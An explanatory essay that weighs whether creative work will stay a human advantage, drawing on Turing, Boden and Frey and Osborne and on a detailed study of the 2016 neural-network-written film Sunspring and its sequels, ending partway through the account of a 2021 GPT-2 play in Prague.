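# Whether Creative Work Is a Lasting Human Advantage over Generative AI: Sunspring and Later Evidence

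## The claim that creative work will stay human

Many people expect creative work to be among the last things that machines do well. They think writers, painters and composers draw on judgment and experience that a computer lacks, so this work will stay human even as software takes over bookkeeping or driving. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in the journal *Work and Occupations*, opens from the premise that creative work has long looked resistant to automation and that generative AI (software that produces text, images or music on request) now challenges that assumption.

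The claim became easier to check once programs began to write whole works. A neural network wrote the script of *Sunspring*, a 2016 short film, and later systems have written plays, stories and poems that researchers could compare with human ones. People mean different things by the claim, and what such comparisons prove depends on which meaning is used.

Some people who claim that creative work will stay human mean that people write better stories than machines do, and that readers who do not know the author will prefer the human ones. Blind evaluation, in which judges are not told who or what wrote the text, tests this. Others mean that a machine may write a competent story, but only people create something new. Blind preferences are weak evidence for this claim because readers often like what is familiar. To test it, a researcher has to compare the work with what already existed, or with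 the machine's other output. Still others mean that people value a poem because a person made it, and would continue to do so even if they could not tell the difference by reading. Researchers can test this by keeping the text fixed and changing what readers are told about its author. According to *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the dispute over whether AI systems are creative depends on the definition a researcher assumes, the tests and cases chosen, and how skilled the human evaluators are.

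### Lovelace and Turing on machine originality

The oldest version of the claim concerns originality. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But in an earlier note she supposed that if the relations between musical pitches could be expressed in the engine's notation, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length. So she did not doubt that a machine could produce music, though presumably she would have credited the originality to whoever wrote the rules.

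Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by written answers alone. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she had evidence about, which leaves open what other machines might do. To the stronger objection, that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. This casts similar doubt on human originality but doesn't show that machines can be original. Turing also answered the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. He thought the claim wrongly assumed that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

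A critic can reply that a sloppy estimate is very different from a poem, and Turing did not expect to convince every critic. He makes a better argument later in the paper, where he considers machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine will often know little about what goes on inside it. Lovelace's phrase about what we know how to order then no longer applies, since nobody ordered the particular result. Turing also quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 had demanded a sonnet written "because of thoughts and emotions felt". No sonnet, however good, could meet that demand, which belongs to the argument over whether art needs a human maker.

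### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly use the standard definition of creativity, which says that a creative product is both novel and effective, though some writers prefer "valuable" or "useful" to "effective". Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that the article setting out this definition is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which is new but worthless, and a copied sonnet, which may be excellent but is not new.

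*Creativity* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects philosophers' objections to the standard definition of creativity, which requires novelty and value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value requirement because an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too fast to work as torture may still be a creative design. Berys Gaut adds the requirement that the product come from an agent, which is why nobody calls a snowflake creative, however new and beautiful its pattern. A program's poem meets the standard definition if it is new and good, but it may never count as creative if the definition also requires an agent with intentions.

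Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew the distinctions that much of the debate still uses. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she separated ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she called P-creative (for "psychological"), from ideas that nobody has had before, which she called H-creative (for "historical"). In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. The distinction is awkward to apply to a language model because its training text very probably included *Macbeth*, which makes it hard to establish that an idea is new to the model.

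Boden also described three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he likened the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds things that the mostly unspoken rules of an established style already allowed. She compares it to leaving the motorway and finding a village that was on the map all along. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. The chemist Kekulé likewise gave up the assumption that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, which let him propose that benzene is a ring.

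She admitted that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. She also thought that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, even for those who make history. She repeated the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against calling a program a failure because it cannot match the best human intelligence, since most people cannot either.

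### Frey and Osborne's barrier

Boden's work influenced the best-known economic version of the claim. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, social intelligence, and creative intelligence.

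They included creativity because human creative values are hard to state clearly enough for a programmer to encode, and those values change over time and between cultures. Producing novelty, they wrote, is not particularly difficult for a computer. To make a subtle joke, though, a computer would need knowledge comparable to a person's and some way to measure how subtle its jokes were. They thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades unless engineers solved this problem.

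To quantify this, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand, with a 1 if machines could fully perform the job and a 0 if not. They described every occupation by nine measures from O\*NET, a US government database of job characteristics. Two of these, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, represented creative intelligence. They trained a statistical classifier on the measures and labels, then used it to estimate the probability of computerization for each of 702 occupations. About 47 percent of jobs were at high risk, while arts and media jobs were at low risk, according to a summary of the study by LSE (2013).

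The classifier matched the researchers' own labels well, scoring nearly 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that their judgments were consistent, but it is not evidence of what machines can do in the arts, because the labels already reflected the researchers' opinion about that.

### How a language model writes

The programs Boden described mostly followed rules that people had written. JAPE, a joke generator from the 1990s, made punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive") from templates for nine types of joke and a network of over 30,000 units of vocabulary. A language model gets its abilities from training to predict text and has no joke templates.

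Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which were single characters in early systems and are words or parts of words in later ones. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 percent and about 4.6 for 1 percent. Over an enormous quantity of text, the model learns spelling, grammar, facts, and how sonnets and sitcoms usually go, because all of these help it predict the next token.

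The model starts from a prompt, the text a person supplies. After "Shall I compare thee to a summer's", it gives nearly all the probability to "day". The program picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the piece ends. It usually picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5, which makes the prose more predictable. At 2 they have about 47, 33 and 19 percent, which makes the prose more varied and eventually incoherent. Turing had already recommended a random element in learning machines, arguing that random search works well when many different answers would satisfy the teacher.

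Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a chosen set of texts, such as one novelist's books. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This bears directly on the barrier of 2013 because nobody has to write down what makes a joke subtle if enough people can say which of two jokes they prefer.

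### The barrier moves

Frey and Osborne conceded much of this in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They recalled that a computer had once lacked what it needed to make jokes, a large database of human jokes and a way to benchmark its own, and said both now existed. They accepted that machines could automate creative tasks that center on recombining existing ideas, but argued that a barrier remained for entirely new work. They wrote that generative AI suits sequels. It might produce another Batman plot, probably a dull one full of holes without human help, but it would not produce *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's 1957 film. They reasoned that algorithms do best where people know what to optimize, such as the score in a video game, and that someone who wants something entirely new cannot specify the target. They asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp would have given to get *Fountain*,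 the urinal he presented as art. Frey told Fortune (2023) that a request for text in the style of Shakespeare works because Shakespeare already existed.

In 2013 the argument that creative work would stay human was that nobody could tell a machine what good work is. Ten years later it was that a machine that has learned what people think is good will aim at consensus. The Duchamp question proves less than it seems to, because it assumes that whatever is new in a work must already be in the request. A publisher who commissions a novel receives something that the commission did not contain.

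Frey and Osborne also argued that models need so much text that they learn mostly from ordinary writing, so they drift toward average human performance and compete with average talent rather than with stars. They added that an algorithm's experience is limited to its data because it does not act in the physical world. They cited a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's. They expected little from larger models because neither training data nor spending seemed likely to grow much.

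That last expectation has not held up. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models so capable that they delayed release until key sectors could strengthen their security. The argument about averages can be tested directly. If it holds, fine-tuning a model on a small body of excellent prose should not make it write much better than ordinary prose.

Frey and Osborne also argued that much of the creativity in all machine writing lies with the person who writes the prompt, chooses among the results and usually edits them. They did not think this would protect writers' incomes. When satellite navigation meant that knowing the streets was no longer valuable, Uber brought in new drivers, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent in the cities it entered. The Oxford Internet Institute summarized their forecast for creative professionals as less automation than elsewhere, but perhaps more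 competition and lower wages.

Opinion is still divided. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, states flatly that generative AI has overcome the old doubts about machines and creative intelligence. Its evidence includes a 2024 study by Gorenz and Schwarz, in which people rated jokes from ChatGPT 3.5 as equally funny as human jokes or funnier. That study measured quality in a very short form, and a joke can be funny without being a new kind of joke, so the result does not test the claim about breakthroughs. Frey has not changed his position on that claim. INET Oxford's profile of him, current in 2026, reports that he and his co-author believe genuinely original creativity remains distinctly human.

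In *Review of the "Hard Problem" of AI* (2025), Mark Runco, a psychologist who co-wrote the article on the standard definition of creativity, rejects claims that AI can be creative, largely because of the processes people use when they are authentically creative. In 2023, he had accepted that a machine's output may be original and effective, and proposed adding authenticity and intentionality to the definition to identify what that output lacks. On his account, a machine can satisfy the standard definition, and the human advantage lies in how people work. Blind tests of the work cannot disprove this advantage, but it also does not help predict which books readers will choose unless they care how a book was made.

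### What "lasting" adds

If expert judges prefer human stories to machine stories in a given year, that shows a gap between those writers and those models. Calling the gap lasting requires a reason why better machines will not close it. Turing listed things that skeptics had insisted no machine would ever do, among them having a sense of humor, falling in love and doing something really new, and remarked that they usually offered no support for these claims. He thought they had seen machines that were ugly, built for one purpose and very short of memory, and had concluded that all machines must be like that.

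In 2009 Boden judged combinational creativity the hardest of her three forms for AI to model. Any program could put two ideas side by side, she wrote, but an apt combination draws on cultural knowledge that a person builds up over a lifetime, and no AI system had that. Programs did much better at exploring a well-defined style. Harold Cohen, who wrote the painting program AARON, called himself a first-class colorist and AARON a world-class one. In 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote that generative AI remixes and recombines existing material with great success. Boden had been right about what the programs of 2009 lacked, and she had acknowledged that AI could in principle overcome the obstacle. Training on vast amounts of text later supplied much of the missing knowledge.

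Some human advantages could last however much the machines improve. If readers value a memoir because its author lived through the events, better machine prose does not remove that reason, although it may matter less when readers cannot find out who wrote the text. A better model might, however, close the gap in quality and originality. One comparison cannot settle whether it will, but similar tests on successive models can show whether the gap is narrowing. Frey and Osborne usefully gave their forecast a time limit, writing in 2013 that computers were unlikely to take over creative work "over the next decade or two", which means until 2033 at the latest.

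## Sunspring, the 2016 film written by a neural network

In the spring of 2016, three years after Frey and Osborne published their forecast, the British director Oscar Sharp and the programmer Ross Goodwin entered *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film, in a London contest and credited its script to a computer program. The program, which they first called Jetson and later Benjamin, was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads text in order and carries a fixed-size memory forward. The script is public and both men have talked at length about the production, so it is possible to tell fairly exactly which parts of the film came from the program and which came from people.

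### The makers and the contest

Goodwin had written presidential proclamations in the Obama White House before he became a freelance ghostwriter. In a March essay, Goodwin (2016) recalled how he wrote large numbers of similar letters. He gave each letter a column in a spreadsheet, with one paragraph to a cell, and wrote all the first paragraphs together, then all the second ones. If the same client wanted a similar batch the next day, he used the spreadsheet to shuffle the cells and then tidied up the result. This cut an eight-hour day to about two hours.

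He then learned to program and built poetry generators. Some of them used Markov chains, which choose each letter or word based on what followed the previous few in a body of text. In December 2015 New York University, where he was a graduate student, let him use its supercomputing cluster. He began training neural networks there with Char-RNN, free code by Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford.

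Sharp had gone to film school at the same university and liked its technologists better than its other filmmakers, as he told Ars Technica, the technology news site that put the film online in June 2016. For years he had wanted to make a film out of random parts, and he had once written a play from snippets of text chosen by rolling dice. So a script that nobody had intended suited him, though a director who wanted a clear story would probably have thrown it away.

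The contest was the 48 Hour Film Challenge, which the SCI-FI-LONDON film festival runs every year. Garrett (2016) explained in *Geekery* that each team receives its own title, line of dialogue and prop description on a Saturday morning and hands in a finished five-minute film 48 hours later. According to CBS News' *Movie written by artificial intelligence is strange and hilarious*, Sharp and Goodwin gave the network the title "Sunspring", a premise about a future with mass unemployment in which young people have to sell their blood, and an opening in which a man pulls a book from a shelf.

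### What people supplied

In the first stage direction of *Sunspring*, a character called H pulls a book from a shelf. H's first sentence is "In a future with mass unemployment, young people are forced to sell blood." The action and the sentence both come from the prompts, and the sentence is probably the line of dialogue the contest required. The network's own writing seems to begin with H's next remark, "That's the first thing I can do."

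The cast stood around a small printer while the script came out, and Sharp assigned the parts at random. Thomas Middleditch, who starred in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, played H, Elisabeth Gray played H2 and Humphrey Ker played C. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller wrote in Nautilus' *Best Screenplay Goes to the Algorithms* that Sharp cut some lines to stay within five minutes and dropped a scene that needed a truck the crew did not have. Otherwise the actors spoke the lines exactly as the network had produced them. Goodwin told Miller that Sharp did not edit for consistency or any other quality. The published script has no truck in it, so it is probably the shortened version.

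The filmmakers kept the script's words but still shaped the story. Sharp said that nothing in the script makes it a love triangle, but the actors interpreted it as one as soon as they read it aloud. He thought people see love triangles that nobody wrote because they have seen so many in films. Ars Technica described the finished film as a tale of romance and murder, although the script contains no explicit killing.

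The best-known image in the film is also partly a human invention. One direction has H speak "to Hauk, taking his eyes from his mouth". To take one's eyes from something normally means to look away, and the network seems to have completed the idiom with an unlikely noun. The filmmakers read it literally, so in the film H spits out an eyeball. Sharp had more trouble with another direction, "He is standing in the stars and sitting on the floor". He turned it into a dream sequence, which he later called a cop-out, and regretted having had only two days to work out what the direction meant.

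Goodwin's program also generated the lyrics for the film's song, after training on a large collection of lyrics that Ars Technica put at 30,000 pop songs and Nautilus at 25,000 folk songs. The singer Tiger Darrow and the musician Andrew Orkin picked the lines that suited their music, which was much more selection than Sharp allowed himself with the dialogue. The credits in *Sunspring*, an entry in the 2017 program of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, also name an editor, Taylor Gianotas, three producers and an executive producer, and list Goodwin as "Writer of Writer".

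The machine-written text came from more than one network. The journalist Annalee Newitz, covering the makers' second film the following year in *AI Writing script for short film*, mentions that a separate model produced the long speech that closes *Sunspring*. Goodwin had trained it on the Cornell Movie Dialogues Corpus, a collection of film conversations, and called it the Soliloquizer. The script supports this account, since the speech is headed "T", a character who appears nowhere else.

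The network learned the format of a screenplay but could not learn proper names, which do not behave like other words and are very hard to predict. "Mulder," for example, appears constantly in one show's scripts and hardly ever in others. Goodwin therefore replaced the characters' names in the training scripts with single letters. The network then wrote a script with two characters called H, and Sharp renamed one of them H2 because the actors kept getting confused. The removal of names was evidently incomplete, because the script still contains a Hauk and a Coffey, neither of whom speaks.

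### How an LSTM writes a script

Goodwin's networks predicted text one character at a time, treating letters, spaces, punctuation marks and line breaks all as characters. To do this well, they needed some record of what came before. An LSTM keeps that record as a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates each time it reads a character.

The update works through gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current character and its own previous state. A forget gate determines how much of each old number survives. An input gate determines how much new information enters. For each number in the memory,

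new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information).

An output gate then determines how much of the memory affects the current prediction, which is a score for every character in the network's alphabet. The program draws one character and feeds it back in, and the loop has no step for deciding what the scene is about.

Suppose one number in the memory records that H is holding a shotgun, though real memory numbers seldom have such a clear meaning. If the forget gate for that number stays at 0.98, about 67 percent of the signal is left after 20 characters and less than 2 percent after 200, which is a few lines of dialogue. A gate at exactly 1 would hold the fact indefinitely. An LSTM can learn to keep a gate close to 1, which is its main advantage over simpler recurrent networks, but it learns to do so only where holding the information improved its predictions in training.

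Training makes that hard over long distances. The network is trained on stretches of text of a set length, and the signal that corrects its parameters travels back only as far as the start of each stretch. Goodwin quoted Karpathy's instructions, which warn that a network trained on stretches of 20 characters might not find any connection that spans more than 20. Goodwin used longer stretches. He advised starting a network off with a sample passage about as long as its training stretch, and the sample he printed is about 170 characters, or some thirty words. If the screenplay network was trained on stretches of similar length, the end of one speech could shape the start of the next, but little in its training would have taught it to connect a revelation with a clue ten pages earlier.

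The layout of a screenplay fits easily inside such a window. A speaker's letter stands on its own line with the speech below it, and the bracket that opens before "smiles" closes seven characters later. These patterns also recur on every page, so even a modest set of scripts contains many thousands of examples of them. Each script contains only one main plot, so the network had very little evidence about how stories develop.

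The training set was small. Ars Technica described it as dozens of screenplays, mostly of films from the 1980s and 1990s, while Ars Electronica and CBS News described it as hundreds of film and television scripts. Both counts can be right, because the opening credits list titles, and the single entry for *The X-Files* covered every script of the show. Sharp said that most of the material was television, including *Stargate SG-1* and every episode of *Star Trek* and *Futurama*. For a while the network kept producing conversations between Mulder and Scully, the agents in *The X-Files*, in which Scully asked what was going on and Mulder explained.

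Goodwin's rule of thumb was that a network of this kind should have about as many parameters as its training text has characters. His first large models had 20 to 25 million parameters. By March 2016 he was training models of 80 to 85 million, which called for 25 to 100 megabytes of text, or 50 to 200 novels. The screenplay network dates from the same months and was probably in that range. His most accurate model by then was one he had trained on the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Its average loss on text it had not seen was just under 0.75 per character, equivalent to giving the right character a probability of a little under one half.

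Despite its limits, the network could write new sentences in cases where Goodwin's Markov chains could only copy. A chain that looks back over many letters soon reaches a string that occurs only once in its source, and it must then copy whatever follows. An LSTM can give sensible probabilities for the next letter even after a string that wasn't in its training text. The difference mattered to Goodwin, who saw no point in a generator that plagiarized its source.

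### Temperature and "I don't know"

The program that draws each character also has a temperature setting, which it applies to the network's scores before it turns them into probabilities. It divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides by the total over all the options:

probability = e^(score ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all options.

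A network that has just written "th" might give "e" a score of 2, "a" a score of 1 and "o" a score of 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Over ten such choices in a row, the chance of picking the most likely letter every time is about 2 percent at temperature 1 and about 24 percent at temperature 0.5.

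The networks Goodwin trained produced repetitive but highly grammatical text at low temperatures and sometimes invented words at high ones. He probably did not use the highest temperatures for *Sunspring*, because every word of its dialogue is real English and the characters repeat themselves a great deal. "I don't know" occurs ten times in about forty speeches, four times as part of "I don't know what you're talking about", and "What do you mean?" occurs three times.

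The makers thought the repetition revealed something about science fiction. Goodwin told Ars Technica that characters in the genre are always questioning and trying to understand their surroundings. Sharp, who had just finished a science fiction screenplay, noticed that he kept wanting somebody to ask what the hell was going on. He called the network's writing the "average version" of everything it was trained on.

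The stock phrases in *Sunspring* have another possible explanation, which one of Goodwin's own experiments supports. Some months earlier he had trained a different kind of network on frames from *The X-Files* and the dialogue spoken over them, hoping it would invent a line for any new picture. It gave nearly every picture the same few lines, among them "I don't know" and "I'm not sure what you want." Goodwin thought this happened because what people say in a scene has little to do with what is on the screen. A network that gets no useful information from its input does best by predicting whatever is common in every context, and vague replies are common throughout television dialogue. The screenplay network lost track of its conversations after a line or two, so it would often have lacked useful information too. Goodwin's observation may still hold, since the stock phrases had to come from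 the scripts, but they are probably more common in *Sunspring* than in science fiction generally.

### Three passages from the script

About a third of the way through, H2 tells H, "I don't want to be honest with you." H replies, "You don't have to be a doctor." H2 is not sure, and doesn't know what H is talking about. H's reply copies the grammar of H2's line, so it sounds like a retort, and H2's confusion is a reasonable response. Each line fits the one before it, but no doctor is mentioned anywhere else, and nobody finds out what H2 was hiding. A viewer can easily take this for two people avoiding a painful subject, which is roughly how actors would play it.

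The stage directions fail differently. Every sentence has a subject, a verb and something for an actor to do, but the man's position and what he is holding change without explanation. After standing in the stars and sitting on the floor, the unnamed man takes a seat on the counter, pulls a camera over to his back and "stares at it". The "it" makes sense because the camera was mentioned only a few words earlier. Then he is on the phone, and then he cuts a shotgun from the edge of the room and puts it in his mouth. A few lines later, a man comes up behind another to protect him and is "still standing next to him", though "still" implies a continuity that the script lacks.

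The closing speech, from the Soliloquizer, is the most coherent. In more than 200 words, it describes a man whom the speaker had to stop and did not want to hurt. The repeated "he" and "him" keep it on one subject, and its tone of guilt and regret barely changes. The speaker goes from "I'm sorry" to "I know I don't like him", then loves him in the next sentence. People in distress do talk like that, but the facts are harder to reconcile. The man was like a baby, was gone, was weak and was a little late, and near the end the speaker plans to go to "the game" with him while a woman the script has not mentioned before fails to turn up. A monologue suits this kind of program because it has only one voice to maintain, and because audiences accept a lot of disorder from an upset character.

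### Reception

The festival's jury put *Sunspring* in the top ten. SCI-FI-LONDON's *48 Hour Challenge Awards* (2016) lists five jurors, including the science fiction novelist Pat Cadigan and Frank Spotnitz, a former writer and producer on *The X-Files*, so the network had been trained on some of his own scripts. Cadigan commented, "I'll give them top marks if they promise never to do this again," which suggests she knew how the film had been written. Ars Technica wrote that the film was up against hundreds of entries, but the same festival page counts just over 1,200 films since the challenge began in 2008, or about 150 a year, though a top-ten place among 150 is still a good result.

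The winner that year was *No Guarantee* (Kino Short Film, *No Guarantee*). SCI-FI-LONDON's *48hr film and 1984, free!* (2017) describes it as a doomed love story in a dystopian future where people can upload their consciousness to escape a dying world. It has a situation that one can sum up in a sentence, which is the most obvious thing missing from *Sunspring*.

Before the final judging, the public could vote online for a favorite among the ten films. Goodwin saw thousands of votes coming in for rival films and concluded that other teams were using bots. In the last hours of the poll, he and Sharp had a program vote for *Sunspring* 36,000 times an hour. Sharp then telephoned Louis Savy, who runs the festival, and confessed on behalf of the AI. Savy found it funny. According to Ars Electronica, the automated votes led to the cancellation of the poll, and the film received an honorable mention.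 The automated voting made the poll useless as evidence of what audiences liked.

Savy also interviewed the network on stage at the award ceremony, with Goodwin's computer displaying the replies. Asked about its nomination, it answered that it was "pretty excited" and could "see the feathers when they release their hearts". The last reply ended with "My name is Benjamin", and the makers adopted the name. The network, which had trained on film dialogue, had produced a sentence that is common there, though articles often report that the AI named itself.

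Critics enjoyed the film and mostly credited the people in it. Gizmodo called the result "a complete mess" but also "charmingly artsy". Kill Screen wrote that it comes to life through the acting and production, and CBS News warned anyone looking for a plot to look elsewhere. No Film School's *An Algorithm Wrote This Movie, and It's Somehow Amazing* (2016) had a warmer headline. In Nautilus, Miller compared the film to David Lynch's work and thought the actors made the lines make sense even though the script does not. Goodwin agreed, telling Miller that it is up to the actor or reader to supply the meaning, and that modern audiences follow difficult lines in Shakespeare for the same reason.

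Ars Technica added that knowing that an AI wrote the film made it more fun to watch. That comment was about the film's novelty, and it makes the applause hard to interpret. A viewer who would have switched off a baffling film by an unknown human writer had a reason to keep watching this one.

### It's No Game and Zone Out

Sharp and Goodwin entered the same contest in each of the next two years. *It's No Game* (2017) is a satire about a Hollywood writers' strike. A producer tells two screenwriters that AI will replace them, and nanobots then force the characters to speak machine-written lines. Newitz reported that Goodwin trained six models for it, including one each on Shakespeare, Golden Age Hollywood, the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin, and David Hasselhoff's dialogue in the 1980s and 1990s series *Knight Rider* and *Baywatch*. In *David Hasselhoff on his AI-generated alter ego 'The HoffBot'*,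 Levitz (2017) interviewed Hasselhoff, who played the character that speaks the last model's lines. Goodwin used subtitle files this time, which contain only speech, so the odd stage directions disappeared. A simpler program with hand-written grammar rules strung together French ballet terms, and the actress Sarah Hay, a former ballerina, danced them.

The film came third in a field that SFcrowsnest's *SCI-FI-LONDON Film Festival 2017 Awards* (2017) put at more than 140 entrants. Newitz noted that the technology had not become any more sophisticated since *Sunspring*. The main changes were a premise that explained why the characters talked nonsense, separate models for separate voices, and a famous actor playing with his own image. The two contests had different juries and rivals, so they are not a controlled comparison, but these changes are a more likely explanation for the better placing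 than any improvement in the network.

Hasselhoff's account of his work is the best evidence of where the emotion came from. He told Newitz that one of his lines, "I don't want to see you anymore", reminded him of conversations with his former wife. He said an actor can give such lines meaning as they become part of him. Thomas Payne, who played one of the screenwriters, said, "As long as you say it with conviction it will work."

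In *Zone Out* (2018), the filmmakers tried to hand nearly all the work to software. McKernan (2018) explained in *Zone Out (via The Brain That Wouldn't Die)* that they gave the program science fiction scripts and footage from two old public-domain films, *The Brain That Wouldn't Die* and *The Last Man on Earth*. Software laid the faces of the *Sunspring* actors over the original faces. People still had to set up the plot and help match the footage to the new dialogue, in which one character asks another, "Are you sure you need a problem?" A shortage of computing power ruled out synthesized speech.

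Firstpost called the film purely the work of an artificial intelligence, but a few lines later described Goodwin and Sharp cobbling together the footage to meet the deadline. McKernan was more critical of that claim than of the film, which he found incoherent but compelling. He compared it to a dream, in which the mind also rearranges familiar material without much regard for logic. Incoherence is less of a problem in a dreamlike film than in a conventional story, because viewers don't expect dreams to make sense. All three films gave viewers a reason to accept an illogical script, with a dream sequence in the first, nanobots in the second and a nightmarish look in the third.

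### What one film can show

*Sunspring* is good evidence that a script with no plan behind it can hold an audience when a skilled director and cast perform it. It is much weaker evidence about how good the script was, because the judges saw only the finished film. The other entries differed in their actors, directors and budgets as well as in having human scripts, and probably few amateur teams had the lead of a current television comedy, as *Sunspring* did.

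A proper test would have had the same cast and director film a second script, by a human writer given the same title, line and prop, and shown both films to judges who did not know which was which. A third script could have been assembled from old screenplays by rolling dice, as Sharp had once made his play. If the dice version had amused the judges as much as *Sunspring* did, the network would have contributed little beyond some strange sentences. If it had not amused them, the local coherence that the LSTM provides, such as a question that gets an answer or an "it" that refers to a camera, would have mattered a great deal. From reading the script, I lean toward the second outcome, but nobody can tell from the film. Sharp and Goodwin were making a contest entry and had no reason to run a control. Researchers who later compared human and machine stories had expert readers judge the text alone,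 without labels.

The script also depended on luck, because the program draws text characters at random. The same network would have printed a different script an hour later, perhaps one with nothing as memorable as the man standing in the stars. The makers described very little selection on the day, so the film is a fairer sample than most machine writing that reaches the public, but it is still only one sample.

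Within those limits, the script bears on the claim that people write better than machines. A competent human screenwriter of 2016 would clearly have written a more coherent story, and none of the people involved suggested otherwise. The evidence on originality is more mixed. The sentences are new, and a few contain images that a person would probably not have thought of, though some of the novelty was plain error, as with the eyeball. But the standard definition of creativity requires effectiveness as well as novelty, and most of the effectiveness came from the people who decided what "standing in the stars" could look like.

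Sharp and Goodwin were unsure what to call the system they had built. They told Ars Technica that an author has to contribute something in their own voice, and that Benjamin only reflected what other people had written. Goodwin started the interview certain that it was a tool and ended it by saying "I think we need a new word for it." In his essay he had compared writing machines to pianos, which do not replace pianists. But the network generated the words, while a piano does not determine which notes are played, so the comparison fits Goodwin, who trained the network, better than it fits the actors, who had to perform whatever it produced.

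The film is very weak evidence for or against what machines can eventually write. The network failed to keep a coherent plot because it trained on short stretches of text from a few hundred scripts at most, identified people only by letters that stood for someone different in every script, and wrote one character of text at a time with no outline. These were limits of that system, not of machines in general. Engineers could use longer stretches of text and more scripts. They could also have a program write the outline before the dialogue, as later script-writing systems did.

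## Later machine-written plays and films

The script of *Sunspring* filled about seven minutes of screen time. Over the next eight years, researchers and filmmakers tried to make works of an hour or more with language models much larger than Goodwin's. The best-documented attempts are a play that opened in Prague in 2021, a writing tool that the AI company DeepMind tested with theatre and film professionals in 2022, and a Swiss feature film of 2024. Each time, people chose, cut or corrected the machine's text before it reached an audience, though some did far more of this than others.

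### The Prague play

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, which turned 100 in 2021. Because Čapek had written about robots, a team from Charles University, the Švanda Theatre and the Academy of Performing Arts in Prague marked the anniversary by having a machine write about people. They called the project THEaiTRE and the play *AI: When a Robot Writes a Play*.

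The team used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. It had about 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about 80 million in Goodwin's bigger networks, and OpenAI had trained it on millions of English web pages. It could continue a document but could not follow a request, because developers only began training models to follow instructions in 2022. The team therefore typed the opening of a script and had GPT-2 continue it.

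*THEaiTRE 1.0* (Rosa, Musil and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The theatre's dramaturg (its literary adviser) entered a setting and the first few lines of dialogue, and the program added more. If he disliked a line, he could delete it and everything after it and have the program try again. He could also type a line himself but rarely did. In *Five Years after the First Theatre Play Generated by GPT-2*, the linguist Rudolf Rosa recalled that an early version of the tool offered five candidates for every line. The theatre people found this slow, and having so much choice made them feel that the script was more their work than the machine's, so the team reduced the candidates to one.

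GPT-2 kept losing characters and inventing new ones. The programmers fixed this by editing its probabilities. At the start of a line, only names from the prompt could appear, and characters who had been silent for a long time became more likely to speak. A slight penalty on repeated text stopped most of the loops in which the model repeated the same lines.

The model's memory was harder to fix. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at once, or roughly 750 words, including both the prompt and its own output. When a scene outgrew the limit, the tool kept the latest 250 tokens, added five earlier lines picked by a ranking algorithm, and permanently dropped the rest. This was enough to keep a scene loosely coherent, but not a whole play. The team therefore generated each scene separately, and the dramaturg linked them by having the same Robot meet somebody new in each one, as in *The Little Prince*.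 Most of the characters go by a role, such as Boy or Psychologist, because the model treated Czech names as Indian or Russian. Naming a character Maria often moved the action to Moscow.

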